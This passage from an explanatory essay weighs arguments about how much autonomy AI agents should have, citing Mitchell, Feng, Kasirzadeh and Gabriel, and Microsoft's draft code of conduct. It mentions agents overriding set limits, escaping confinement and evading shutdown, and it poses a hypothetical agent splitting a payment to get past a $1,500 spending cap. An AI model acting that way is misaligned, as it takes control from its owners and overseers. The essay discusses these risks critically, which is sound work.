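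A certificate also would not show whether the user reads the agent's requests before approving them. Feng and colleagues list this among the unsolved problems of level 4.

### Should anyone build a fully autonomous agent?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents. They reviewed agent products and research, and considered how increasing autonomy affects 14 values, such as accuracy, privacy and safety. Some benefits grow, since an agent that needs less guidance can be more helpful. But risks to privacy, safety and security also grow, because people hand over more control to a system that makes mistakes.

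Their argument depends mainly on who controls the code an agent can use. At the first four levels of their scale, developers control it and can, for example, block the agent from contacting outsiders. An agent that can write and run any code might cause a breach that no developer foresaw, or override the limits people have set. Mitchell and colleagues find no clear benefit that would justify this risk, and recommend semi-autonomous agents that leave people some control.

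They also cite a false alarm in 1980, when computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and discovered the error. The example shows the value of an independent check before an irreversible action. The check may not always need to be human, since comparing one system with another revealed the error.

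One objection to Mitchell and colleagues' definition is that it covers too much. Agents that write a program, run it and correct it now produce millions of lines of useful code, and running that code in an isolated container restores much of the developer's control. Mitchell and colleagues can reasonably answer that they oppose only code that goes beyond predefined constraints, but then they object to the lack of constraints rather than to writing code as such.

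Another reply is that the danger depends on where the agent works. AlphaGo, for example, needs no supervision during a game and puts nobody at risk. Feng and colleagues think that careful development of level 5 agents may be justified in a closed environment, such as a simulation, where the agents' actions can't affect the outside world. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel are more cautious and consider full autonomy undesirable unless a system's effects are wholly contained, its capabilities are significantly limited, and it is reliably aligned with human aims. They also note that safety researchers worry about highly capable agents escaping confinement, so a closed environment offers less protection as models improve.

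The strongest argument for giving agents more autonomy is that human involvement can make results worse. Feng and colleagues suggest that this could happen when the information is too complex for the user to understand. The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is a plausible case, since few people could have usefully approved its individual steps, and the computer checked them more reliably. But the researchers' decision to switch scaffolds after the early attempts failed was essential. The case is good evidence for letting agents take many steps alone, but it gives no reason to remove people's ability to stop or redirect them.

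The two sides are closer than the title of Mitchell and colleagues' paper suggests. Feng and colleagues require an emergency off switch even at level 5, and Mitchell and colleagues want people always to keep "some level of control". They could still disagree about whether a switch is enough, since it does little good if the agent can send $1,000 in a second and its owner doesn't read the log until the next morning.

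Mitchell and colleagues make a strong case against agents that nobody can restrict or stop. Their case against long unsupervised runs is weaker, because they rely on reasoning and examples and do not measure how often harm occurs at each level of autonomy. In early 2025 they reported that technology companies were holding back agents that make purchases autonomously, but by late 2026 Andon Labs was giving agents their own debit cards.

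Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, published in September 2026, ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). It requires Microsoft's models to accept being shut down, and to fail a task rather than work around the rules. If every suitable bicycle cost more than the agent's $1,500 limit, an agent that followed the code would have to report failure, even if it could get past the limit by splitting the payment in two.

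These rules would apply both to a model that needs approval for every step and to one that runs unattended. They address a weakness of every permission-based scale, which is that an agent may exceed its permissions. But Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and planned for a revised version to guide development from 2027. Until tests show that models follow such rules under pressure, an owner still needs a spending cap and an off switch that work even if the model does not comply.
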